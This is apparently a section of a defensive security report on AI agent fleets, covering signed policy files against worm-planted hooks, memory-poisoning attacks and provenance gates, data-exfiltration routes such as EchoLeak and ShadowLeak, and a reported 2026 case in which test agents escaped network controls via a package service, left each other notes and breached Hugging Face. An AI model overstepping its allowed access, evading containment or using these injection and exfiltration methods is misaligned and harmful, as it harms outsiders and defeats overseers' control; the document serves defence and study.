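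Mini Shai-Hulud shows two limits of the defences that worked against AgentWorm. First, an ordinary program running under the developer's account wrote the files, so removing the agent's permission to edit its settings wouldn't have helped. Second, a coding agent needs to change the project it is working on. If its sandbox saves those changes, a package installed there can add a hook to them, and the hook will run when somebody opens the project outside the sandbox. A broker may not detect the hook either, because the harness runs it directly and the model makes no tool call.

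### Moving, signing and checking the files

Matsuoka recommends keeping policy in a separately authenticated system and verifying it at the start of each session. He reports no test of this design, so the argument for it is based on how it works. Building it takes five steps.

The first is to list every file that acts as policy.

| Kind of file | What it controls | What an attacker could add |
|---|---|---|
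| Startup prompts and identity files | The model's standing instructions | A rule to delete files when a certain email arrives |
| Hooks | Commands the harness runs at set moments | A credential stealer that runs at every start |
| Editor tasks | Commands the code editor runs | The same program, run when a folder opens |
| Tool schemas and lists of tool servers | Which tools the model has and how it should use them | A tool whose description asks for passwords |
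| Approval settings and broker rules | Which calls need a person, and which the broker refuses | Permanent approval for every shell command |

Tool schemas are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports that another worm, SANDWORM_MODE, added rogue tool servers to the settings of AI assistants. A server can also show a harmless description during approval and replace it later, so Matsuoka would require a new approval after every change. Memory doesn't belong on the list, because the agent has to write to it while it works.

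The owner can check the list by starting the harness in a test project and recording every file it opens before the first request. If a configuration file appears in that record but not on the list, the list is incomplete.

The second step is to move the files to a store that requires a separate login. Neither the agent nor the developer's everyday account can write to it. Each machine gets a read-only copy.

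The third step is to sign them. A digital signature uses two keys: a private key that creates the signature and a public key that anyone can use to check it. Signing each file separately isn't enough, because an attacker could still add a file or combine old versions with new ones. It is better to sign one manifest, M, that lists every file's path and hash along with a version number and an expiry date:

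s = Sign(private key, M)

The fourth step is to verify the manifest at session start. A small launcher, which runs under an account that neither the agent nor the developer's programs can control, starts the harness only if all of these are true:

- The public key confirms that s is a valid signature of M.
- Every listed file is present and its hash matches.
- The harness will load no policy file that M doesn't list.
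- The manifest hasn't expired, and its version is no older than the last one this machine accepted.

Without the last check, an attacker could restore an old, weaker policy whose signature is still valid. The launcher also has to give the harness the exact copies it checked, or a program could replace a file between the check and the loading. If the harness rereads a file during the session, the file needs to be checked again. When a check fails, the agent doesn't start.

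The last step is to send all changes through review. An agent may propose a change but can't approve or sign one, and the person who requests a change shouldn't also approve it. The reviewer needs to see all the text the model will receive, including any part of a tool description that the normal interface hides.

Suppose the company in the running example has done all this, and an infected agent asks another agent to add a step to its own startup file. The second agent may be fooled into trying, but the write fails. If it proposes the change instead, a reviewer sees a request to send a block of text to every new member of a channel. If a developer installs a package infected with Mini Shai-Hulud, the launcher finds a hook that isn't in the manifest and refuses to start the agent in that project. The package has already stolen whatever credentials it could reach, but it can't use the agent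 to run again.

### When a worm dies out

An owner may be able to stop a worm without making every infection impossible. Matsuoka illustrates this with a fleet in which networked agents can write messages and shared files, while more isolated agents still read some of what the networked ones produce. He invented figures for the average number of lasting new infections that one infected agent causes before someone removes it.

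| Infected agent | New networked infections | New isolated infections |
|---|---|---|
| Networked, before controls | a = 0.75 | b = 0.40 |
| Isolated, before controls | c = 0.55 | d = 0.45 |
| Networked, after controls | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Isolated, after controls | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Before the controls, each agent infects fewer than one other of its own kind on average, so an infection confined to either group would die out. But infection can also spread between the groups. One infected networked agent leads to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 networked infections within its own group, counting itself. These four infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents. Each of those leads to 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.82 infections among the isolated agents, for a total of about 2.9. These infect 2.9 × 0.55 ≈ 1.6 networked agents, so each round trip between the groups multiplies the number of infections by 1.6.

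In general, when a and d are both below one, the worm spreads if

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here that is 0.220 > 0.1375. After the controls it would require 0.008 > 0.572, which is false.

The table's four numbers before the controls form a matrix, B, and its spectral radius, ρ(B), is the factor by which new infections eventually grow from one generation to the next. For a two-by-two matrix like this one,

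ρ(B) = [(a + d) + √((a + d)² − 4(ad − bc))] / 2

Before the controls, the radius is (1.20 + √0.97)/2 ≈ 1.092, and one infected networked agent leads to an average of 1.15, 1.26 and 1.38 new infections in the next three generations. After the controls, the radius is 0.381, and the averages fall to 0.43, 0.17 and 0.06. Immutable startup files are only one of the controls behind this drop, along with isolating messages, quarantining imported material and removing infections faster.

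Matsuoka's model also allows a calculation for persistence alone. Each entry in the matrix is a product:

B = contacts per unit of time × time infected × chance of delivery × chance of success × chance of lasting infection

Immutable startup files lower the last factor, the chance of lasting infection. If that chance falls by the same proportion everywhere, all the entries and the radius fall by that proportion too. To bring the radius below one, the chance has to fall by a little under 8.5 percent, since 1 − 1/1.092 ≈ 0.084. For example, a 60 percent chance would need to drop to about 55 percent. Protecting only the networked agents would require a fall of about 13 percent, compared with about 25 percent for protecting only the isolated agents, so the networked ones should come first.

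The required fall is only 8.5 percent because the invented fleet starts just above the threshold. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an infected agent running Minimax-M2.5 and meeting five others would infect 4.2 of them in a single round, so an 8.5 percent fall would make little difference. Even if the most effective written warning held the attack's success rate to 37 percent, five contacts would still produce 1.85 new infections per round. Blocking unauthorised writes to the startup file reduces this kind of infection to zero.

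Cleaning up infected agents is a poor substitute, because a cleaned agent with a writable startup file can catch the worm again. In a simulated population of 40,000 agents, each meeting five others per round, removing half the infections every round still left between 37 and 58 percent of the agents infected, depending on the model. Both calculations make strong simplifying assumptions, such as that agents infect each other independently, so they are better for comparing designs than for predicting outbreaks.

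### How protected policy fails

Companies probably lose this protection most often in emergencies. If a bad rule stops all of a company's agents, someone will want to switch off the check and may forget to switch it back on. Everyday annoyance can also lead people to weaken the check. Zhang and colleagues found a complaint from an OpenClaw user who was spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and loosened the setting. In another report, choosing "Always Allow" for a harmless command that prints the user's name also permitted the entire shell.

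An owner should therefore prepare exceptions in advance. An exception can be a signed policy like any other, limited to certain agents and actions, that expires after a few hours. The launcher rejects it after that, so nobody has to remember to cancel it.

Anyone who steals the signing key can issue policies that pass every check. The Mini Shai-Hulud malware searched more than 80 environment variables and 130 file paths for credentials, including the folder where developers keep their SSH keys, so the signing key shouldn't be on a developer's computer. A separate signing service can hold it and sign only changes that two people have approved. Malware that can't copy the key may still be able to request signatures while an authorised person is logged in, so those approvals should take place on another device. If the key is stolen, every launcher needs a new public key, delivered by a route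 that the stolen key doesn't control.

A valid signature gives no protection if the harness also obeys unsigned files. Coding agents often look for instructions in whatever folder they open, which is why Codex followed a planted file in a Downloads folder. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a later worm that added such files to five code repositories in 49 seconds. All of its changes were unsigned and appeared under the name of GitHub's automation service, with a note about routine updates. Checking only the main branch would miss many such files. OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud weaponizes tasks.json files* reports that Mini Shai-Hulud wrote to as many as fifty branches of a repository.

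The launcher's third check is meant to catch these files, but it will also reject legitimate settings in outside projects because the company hasn't signed them. The safest default is to ignore hooks and instructions from outside projects until someone has reviewed them. Some of those projects will then work less smoothly, so people will request more exceptions.

A policy can be validly signed and still be harmful. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the TanStack packages of 11 May carried valid certificates of origin because the attackers had published them through the project's own release system. Attackers could get a harmful policy signed in the same way, or an authorised reviewer could miss a harmful line and sign it. AgentWorm's instructions, for example, were written to look like routine office procedure. A program can at least show whether a change to the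 broker's rules permits anything new, as Progent's solver does before asking for approval. No such test exists for a startup prompt in ordinary English, so the prompt shouldn't grant the agent its permissions.

A mistake in a signed policy can also do more damage than an infection in one agent's startup file, because the store sends the policy to the whole fleet. In Matsuoka's terms, the company has closed the route from agent to agent but is still open to a poisoned release. It can limit the damage by giving each new policy to a few agents first and waiting before updating the rest. If something goes wrong, it should reissue the previous policy under a new version number, since the launchers will refuse the old number.

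## Recording where memories come from

An owner can lock an agent's startup files but not its memory, because the agent has to write to memory while it works. Anything the agent reads may end up there, and a false record can influence an action weeks later, under the owner's authority. The control in this section lets the agent keep writing, but it records where each memory came from and limits what memories from outside can lead the agent to do. In Matsuoka's deletion chain, it acts on two stages, seeding and dormancy in memory.

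### How a record gets in and comes back

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the harness or a separate memory program saves selected material, often as short facts or summaries. When a new request arrives, the same software searches for similar records and adds them to the prompt. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this search ranks records by similarity without checking whether they can be trusted, so a well-worded false record can rank as high as a true one.

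Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels through which text gets into memory.

- Explicit instruction: the agent reads a command to remember something and stores what the command specifies.
- Standing policy: the agent's startup prompt tells it to save anything relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
- Compaction: when the context fills up or the session ends, the model condenses the conversation into a summary, which the harness saves.
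- Experience to procedure: the agent turns a task it has just finished into a reusable skill.

Each channel suits a different attack. A web page can contain an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor login. A network guide can describe re-entering passwords at a certain address as standard procedure, and the agent may save this because it looks useful, even though the guide contains no instruction to save it. To exploit compaction, an attacker repeats a claim in several documents, because the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. To exploit the skill channel, an attacker sets up a task with one harmful step and lets the agent save the whole procedure.

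Dash and colleagues tried 3,240 such cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same model running both. The attacker's record got into memory in 34 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 67 percent on Hermes. Records that got in influenced a later session 17 percent of the time on OpenClaw and 65 percent on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for Hermes. Hermes saves material more readily and loads its memory into every session, whereas an OpenClaw agent has to search its memory.

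The best of four filters designed for prompt injection caught 84 percent of attacks that contained telltale wording, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5 percent of those that read like ordinary facts or past experience.

### Storing, retrieving and acting

Studies of poisoned memory use the word "success" for different stages of an attack, so their headline figures aren't comparable.

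AgentPoison, from 2024, assumes an attacker who can write to the memory directly. The attacker plants harmful examples and optimises a trigger phrase so that any request containing it retrieves the examples. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that retrieval worked 82 percent of the time and the attack had its intended effect 62.6 percent of the time. The survey by Yang and colleagues gives a figure of over 80 percent, which is probably the retrieval rate.

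MINJA needs no direct access to the memory. The attacker asks the agent an ordinary question about a chosen term and appends a prompt that leads the agent to store a malicious record about that term. The same survey reports an average success rate of 76.8 percent for MINJA. MemoryGraft (2025) plants accounts of made-up successes, which the agent then imitates. MemMorph (2026) disguises its records as technical facts that make the agent choose the wrong tool. Matsuoka reports success rates of up to 85.9 percent with only three records.

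*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) reproduced the last two attacks on eight undefended models. MemoryGraft led to the harmful action in 41 percent of runs and MemMorph in 27 percent. These results suggest that the 85.9 percent figure is a best case for the attacker, but they don't refute it, because Louck's models and tasks differ from the originals.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often AI assistants store, retrieve and act on a planted memory. In this attack, which they call sleeper memory poisoning, a hidden prompt in a document makes the assistant store an invented fact about its user, such as that they want all exported files uploaded to a certain address. When the fact concerned an action by the agent, GPT-5.5 stored it in 91.5 percent of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5 percent. The six models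 differed much less in the later stages. A later request on a related subject retrieved the record 94 to 98 percent of the time, and the agent then acted on it in 60 to 89 percent of cases. An unrelated request retrieved it only 13 to 18 percent of the time. With related requests, the full attack succeeded in 3 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model.

The choice of memory software matters too. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), a different team from the survey's, showed an agent one poisoned message and followed the message through later tasks on five memory systems.

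| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 9% |

Graphiti stored the poison almost every time but retrieved it least often. In one banking run, it saved the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only facts about how people and things were related, which did not include the attacker's instruction. This protection was an accidental side effect of Graphiti's design.

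A memory that holds a lot of harmless material is harder to poison. When the agents began with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, the tuned attack affected at most about 5 percent of later tasks on any system and none on Letta. On Memora, it still worked at least once in 45 percent of runs.

Yang and colleagues also found that poison spreads from one memory record to another. An agent that acts on a poisoned record may save a new record of what it did. A later search can find both, and the second record makes the instruction look like established practice.

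### What each record carries

Suppose an outside contractor emails the company in the running example on 3 March. The email recommends that staff clear all repositories, stored versions and backups before rebuilding after a storage fault during an audit. An agent that sorts the mail saves a one-line summary in the shared memory. With provenance, the record might look like this.

| Field | What it holds | Value for this record |
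|---|---|---|
| Origin | The channel through which the material arrived | External email |
| Author | The account or agent that wrote the record | Mail agent 4 |
| Tenant | The team or customer whose agents may read it | Operations |
| Type | Fact, procedure or permission | Fact: a contractor recommended this |
| Confidence | How far to rely on it | Low |
| Derivation | The messages and records behind it | The email of 3 March |
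| Expiry | When the harness stops retrieving it | 1 June |

Existing systems record some of the items on this list. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records the agent that created each memory, the protocol it arrived through, a trust score and every later change. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds a digital signature and a list of the records each new record came from, but no tenant or expiry date.

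The harness has to record each memory's origin from the channel it arrived through, never from its text. Otherwise, the sender of an email could claim to be the owner. Confidence needs a similar restriction. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows that if a trust score depends only on content, an attacker can earn a high score just by sounding sure. Its remedy is to score the origin and the content separately and use the lower score.

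The type determines who may write the record. It is reasonable to let any agent save a fact if its origin stays attached. A procedure is riskier because agents follow it step by step, so an agent may draft one, but a person should approve it before other agents can use it. Permissions don't belong in memory. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites one study in which consolidating memories kept a claim but erased the limits on who could act on it, and another in which the software that writes memories recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even without an attacker. An owner who wants to grant a lasting permission should put it in the signed policy.

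### Labels that survive a summary

The agent's summary of the contractor's email is harder to recognise as outside material than the email itself, because the agent wrote it in its own words and saved it under its own name. Louck calls this laundering and describes two other ways to do it. An attacker can get a trusted tool to repeat his text, or plant the same claim in several places so that the copies seem to confirm each other.

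Signatures don't prevent laundering, since the agent really did write the summary. The harness has to carry the label forward. Louck's design does this by giving any new text the label of the least trusted material it draws on, much as the graded session labels do.

Ouyang and Hou use a finer rule. They number trust levels from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number is worse. Each earlier record p in the agent's context gets a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new record c. The new record then takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

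trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

This keeps a record from inheriting a bad label from something that merely happened to be in the prompt. But MemLineage treats a new record as trusted when no parent exceeds the threshold, so a label can disappear after repeated summaries. Suppose the agent summarises its own summaries, and the measured influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 percent each time, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the external label survives four rounds and disappears in the fifth. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this default by fooling the model that estimates the weights, and say that an owner can change the default to untrusted, which causes more false alarms. The untrusted default seems clearly better for a memory that can lead to deletions.

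A derived record should also expire no later than the first of its sources to expire. If each summary started a new 90-day period, the contractor's advice could keep being renewed after his email expired, and the copies that Yang and colleagues observed could also persist indefinitely. Waiting for poisoned records to lose their influence isn't enough, because on Letta the tuned attack still affected about 15 percent of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attacker's message.

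### Asking again before acting

Labels do nothing until something checks them, and the time to check is when the agent proposes an action with serious consequences. Louck's gate makes the decision in this order:

1. If no untrusted record influenced the value that matters, such as the payee, allow the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted sources confirm that value, allow it.
3. If the user has freshly authorised this exact action, allow it once.
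4. Otherwise, refuse.

As in AGATE, the user's authorisation covers only the exact call, so changing the payee voids the authorisation. MemLineage can also repair a call. If the account number for a payment came from an untrusted note and a verified bill contains the right one, the gate can use the number from the bill instead.

In the example of the contractor's advice, the company has since given one agent the job of deleting retired repositories and changed the broker's rules to allow this, so the broker alone no longer stops every deletion.

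On 12 May, an email arrives about a storage fault during an audit. The clean-up agent searches the shared memory and retrieves the summary, which still carries its external label. The agent then asks the company's own server for a list of repositories and proposes deleting the first one. The gate finds that the proposal is partly based on a record from an outside email. No retention schedule or other trusted source supports the deletion, and no one has authorised it, so the gate blocks the deletion and logs the record's identifier. The company can use the derivation field to find the email and everything else agents derived from it.

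The gate has to be stricter here than in Louck's or Ouyang and Hou's descriptions, which concentrate on the values in a call. Checking values can stop a payment whose account number came from an email. In the deletion, however, the repository's name came from a trusted server and only the idea of deleting it came from the contractor, so a check on the name alone could let the deletion through. For irreversible actions, the safer rule is to require fresh authorisation whenever any untrusted record is in the agent's context. People will have to approve more actions, but deleting a repository is rarely urgent.

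### What tests of these rules found

Louck compared several kinds of defence on eight models. In the laundering tests, the attacker disguised the record's origin in one of the three ways described above.

| Defence | Harmful action, direct attack | Harmful action, laundered record | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
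| Tracing which record led to which | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Labels within one session, as in CaMeL | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin fixed at writing, with Louck's gate | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Labels that last only one session make no difference here because they depend on the memory being clean to begin with. In a separate test on Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded in 50 percent of undefended runs and in none of the runs with the gate. The gate's decision takes 1.3 microseconds, while asking a model whether a record looks malicious takes about two seconds.

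The loss of usefulness is harder to judge. The gate allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources confirmed, but it always required the user's approval when the only support came from outside. Louck doesn't measure how often that would happen in a real office. When Louck removed confirmation by trusted sources, task completion fell from 96 to 77 percent.

The zeros are less impressive than they look because Louck designed both the defence and the benchmark, and assumes that the harness always labels the origin correctly. Given correct labels, a gate that refuses any unconfirmed action based on outside material will stop these attacks almost by definition. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), taking provenance into account cut the success of injected memories from about 80 percent to zero, but an attacker who could forge a record's origin regained some of that success.

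MemLineage also completely stopped three kinds of attack in a test with scripted attacks and no live model. Signatures alone stopped only the one in which the attacker wrote to the store under an unregistered identity. Ouyang and Hou then used a live model on six banking tasks from AgentDojo. Without a defence, the attack worked on one task. It worked on all six when they deliberately made the agent easier to fool, and on none once they added MemLineage. Each memory operation took less than a millisecond.

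Instructions to the model are a weaker alternative. Pulipaka and colleagues optimised a prompt that tells the assistant not to save memories because of instructions in a document. The prompt cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored invented preferences from 95 to 6.2 percent, but an attack adapted to the new prompt raised it back to 64.6 percent.

There is less evidence about the running example's biggest weakness, a memory that many agents share. Louck's study and the one by Dash and colleagues both exclude shared memory. *Forget to Improve* did test poison that passes from one agent to another, and taking provenance into account cut its success rate from more than 60 percent to about 3 percent. A forged origin weakens that defence, so a fleet's owner still has to keep the provenance labels correct when one agent writes a record and another reads it.

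### Origin is not truth

A memory can be false even when its recorded origin is accurate. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted simple false statements in an agent's memory, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. These statements were 1.2 percent of the memory store and cut the agent's accuracy on questions about its memory from 85 to 30 percent. A four-stage filter that caught 83 percent of hidden instructions in another test let through all 360 false statements. To tell that the playlist count was wrong, for example, it would have had to know the correct number already.

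Karunanidhi tried ranking trusted records higher in a memory system his own company had designed, and had trouble making it work. At the original setting, a record's origin could make up for a difference in similarity of at most 0.175, but the false records gained 0.32 by imitating the wording of the question, so the ranking gave no measurable protection. A much heavier penalty on untrusted records raised accuracy under attack from 32 to 70 percent in a store where most outside material was harmless. In another store, where the true answers had also come from outside, the same penalty pushed the true answers far down the ranking for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4 percent.

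Strict rules about reading therefore discard useful memories, and an agent that sorts mail or does research gets nearly all its information from outside. It makes more sense to let agents read outside records and restrict only the actions that follow from them, as Louck's gate does. False records can still distort the agent's answers, though, and Louck found that this remained common under every defence tested. The gate can't catch these answers, just as the broker couldn't catch the false bank details for Acme.

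Trusted people can also be deceived. If an employee believes a fraudulent letter and tells the agent to remember the new account number, the record's origin is "user", and the gate treats it as trusted. Requiring two trusted sources helps only if they are independent. If a clerk copied the number from the same letter into both the supplier database and the accounting system, a match between them doesn't confirm the number. Comparing memories with each other has a similar flaw. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that fills the store with forged records that agree with each other, until they form the consensus.

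A more common problem occurs when an agent summarizes a day's work in one paragraph. A single outside email gives the whole paragraph an external label, including the parts that came from the owner. Long sessions have the same over-tainting problem, but in a saved summary it lasts for weeks. Saving one record per source avoids most of it, but takes more storage and loses some of the connections that make summaries useful.

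An implant in the model's weights creates no memory record to label. A model trained to delete repositories when it reads certain words would propose the deletion without retrieving anything from memory. If those words came from a trusted user, the gate would detect no untrusted material in the proposal's origins and would allow it under its first rule. To stop the deletion, the broker would then have to refuse it on other grounds.

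## Restricting where data can go

A model with an implant in its weights can still propose sending the customer list to a stranger. But as Matsuoka points out, a model on a machine with no network connection can't contact its maker or anyone else, whatever its weights encode. Data leaves only if a tool, the harness or some other part of the system provides a path out, known as egress. Closing these paths removes one condition of the data-theft chain.

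OpenAI's guide for security teams, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), points out that a company can't always undo a disclosure, so it has to stop the data before it leaves.

### The exits and the layers that close them

Data can leave most agent systems in more ways than their owners intended, partly because a request can carry data in its address as well as in its contents. If an agent opens a web address that ends in a customer's phone number, the number appears in the site's log even if the page doesn't exist.

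| Exit | How the data leaves | Where to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests from tools or the shell | In the address or the uploaded content | Operating system, which blocks direct connections, and a network proxy, which allows listed addresses |
| Email and chat messages | In the text or an attachment | Broker, which checks the recipient |
| Images that load automatically | In the image's address, when the user's screen fetches it | Display, which refuses outside images |
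| Links | In the address, when someone clicks or a program makes a preview | Display, which removes unlisted links and switches off previews |
| Name lookups | In the name, which travels to whoever runs that domain | Operating system and network, which answer only for listed names |
| Package proxies | In a request that the proxy forwards to the internet | Network rules on the package proxy itself |
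| Browsing on the provider's servers | In a request that never crosses the company's network | Provider's settings, or a broker that runs before the provider's tool |

The operating system and the network should block every outside connection from the agent's machine except through a proxy. The proxy makes web requests on the agent's behalf and can reject any address that isn't on its allowlist. This block also applies to programs that the agent writes and runs in a shell, which a broker can't check in detail. OpenAI's guide warns that a shell with unrestricted outbound network access can bypass the controls above it. If the proxy also looks up domain names, the agent's machine doesn't need to look up outside names.

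Because most web traffic is encrypted, an ordinary proxy can check the name of a site but not the rest of the address or the contents of an upload. To allow only one page on a site, or to allow reading but not uploading, an owner has to let the proxy decrypt the agent's traffic.

The broker needs to check email recipients, because the connection to the mail server looks the same whether the recipient is a customer or a thief. If the company in the running example lets its support agent reply only to the person who wrote in, an attacker can still write in and receive other customers' data in the reply. The company should therefore also limit the agent, while it handles a ticket, to the records of the customer who sent the ticket.

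It is easy to overlook that data can leak through the display, because the agent may never make a tool call. The agent writes an answer that references an image on the attacker's site, and the user's browser fetches it. The broker has no tool call to refuse, so the chat window has to block the image.

OpenAI's guide recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits and testing tools in combination. It also recommends reviewing a connection to an outside service whenever it changes, because an update may allow a read-only connection to send data.

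### Why one agent should not both read secrets and send freely

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Each is a normal thing to want from an assistant. He lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by preventing stolen data from reaching the attacker, though the models could still follow a stranger's instructions.

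Someone who connects tools from different suppliers can complete the trifecta without noticing. One supplier's tool reads private files, another's reads web pages, and a third's sends messages. Sometimes one package contains all three. Willison describes a set of GitHub tools that could read private code, read public bug reports that anyone can write, and propose code changes that outsiders could see. Few people would think of proposing a code change as sending a message. In a later post, Willison describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. Hidden text in an online guide got the agent to collect passwords and code from the user's files and send them to a malicious site through a browsing tool.

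Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this argument into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run on its own. At minimum, a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the inbox. If the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders (B and C), the instruction never reaches it. If it can't access private data (A and C), it has no inbox to forward. If it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft (A and B), the forwarding fails.

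Meta also gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web while holding its user's personal details. The assistant may open only addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it constructed itself. This stops it from writing the user's passport number into a web address, though it can still leak a little information through its choice of which address to open.

The properties can change during a session. An agent could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its connection before opening internal files, much like the ratchet that removes a task's ability to send. A company could also use one agent to browse and another to read secrets, and let material pass only from the first to the second. Hostile text could still distort the second agent's answer, but that agent could not send the secrets out.

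Willison likes much of the rule but objects, in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, that it treats the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. This objection seems right, and the problem arises because C covers both sending data out, which is harmless if the agent has no secret data, and actions such as deleting a public website, which is harmful whatever data the agent has. Meta acknowledges that the rule isn't sufficient against other threats, such as excessive privileges.

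Requiring a person to approve an agent's messages doesn't prevent the agent from disclosing data through another permitted path. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The approval restricts only those replies, so an owner who relies on it has to block the other paths first.

### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Willison's list includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents. The security firm Aim Labs disclosed the attack on it, EchoLeak, in June 2025. EchoLeak combined four ordinary functions: receiving mail, searching it, showing images and fetching web content.

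The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, it retrieves the email along with internal material. Following the email's instructions, Copilot writes an answer with an image reference whose address contains some of the internal material. The employee's browser loads the image without a click. Microsoft's display rules blocked images from unlisted sites but allowed some of Microsoft's own services. One of those services would fetch an outside address on request, so the data reached the attacker through a permitted destination. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

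ShadowLeak, disclosed by the security firm Radware in September 2025, sent data out by a different route. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can read a connected Gmail account and browse the web. Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox and then asked the agent to research that inbox. The agent collected personal details from other messages and opened a web address that contained them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not from an image loading on the victim's screen, so neither the company's firewall nor image blocking could have stopped it. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings, and Radware knew of no victims.

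Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, which shows that both paths worked but not that criminals used them. Blocking outside images would have stopped EchoLeak but not ShadowLeak. Against ShadowLeak, an owner could disconnect the mailbox, switch off the agent's browsing or wait for OpenAI to fix it.

### How much an allow-list still lets out

Suppose a proxy allows only 50 complete web addresses, and the agent may make 100 requests a day. The agent can't add anything to an address or upload anything, but it can still send a message by choosing which addresses to request. This works if the attacker can see the choices in order, for example by watching the network outside the company.

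One choice among 50 carries log₂ 50 ≈ 5.64 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In a day, the choices carry at most

100 × log₂ 50 ≈ 564 bits

which is about 70 characters of plain text. A 128-bit encryption key could get out in 23 requests. A one-megabyte customer list would take almost 39 years.

A series of n requests among m addresses carries up to n × log₂ m bits. Limiting the number of requests is more effective than trimming the list of addresses. Halving the list to 25 addresses removes only one bit per request and leaves 464 bits a day, while halving the number of requests leaves 282. Hiding the order of requests also helps. A thief who sees only how many times the agent requested each address that day gets at most about 132 bits, though that is still just enough for the key. These figures leave out the timing of requests, which could carry more.

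A list of approved sites is a much weaker restriction than a list of approved complete addresses. If the agent can write 2,000 characters of its own after the site's name, using an alphabet of 64 symbols, each character carries six bits. A hundred requests could then carry 1.2 million bits to anyone who can read the site's logs, over 2,000 times as much as with a list of complete addresses. Ordinary text can also carry hidden data, so a message that looks innocent to the person approving it may still contain a secret.

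An allow-list with fixed addresses and a request limit therefore protects a large database well but a password poorly. A password is safer in the broker, as in aiAuthZ.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that agents in their hacking tests had acted against real outsiders. The agents' tasks were to break into things, and some of their usual safeguards were switched off, so these cases are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do the same. But they do show which network boundaries stopped a capable agent that was trying to get past them.

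According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, its test machines had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI intended agents to use the service only for packages, but nothing fully enforced this. In May, agents used it to leave each other notes. They didn't need to exploit a flaw because their shared login let them write to the service. Later that month, some agents exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

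By early July, agents had taken administrative control of the package service, and their activity knocked it offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login and blocked the vulnerable functions it had found. Within two days of the rebuilt service going online, agents were reaching the internet through it again. On 9 July, one agent tried a direct connection, which the outbound network controls blocked, and then reached the internet through the package service.

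From there, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July to look for answers to their test. They used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and logins they had found that other people had accidentally published. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

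The direct block worked as OpenAI designed it, but it didn't contain the agents. Fixing the known flaws in the package service didn't contain them either, because the service still connected their machines to the internet, and one more flaw was enough to reopen the path. OpenAI eventually removed the service from that environment.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also had warnings, but missed several and failed to act on them. On 27 June, for instance, an alert led staff to the agents' activity in the package service, and the on-call team decided the test could continue. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of May and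 June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

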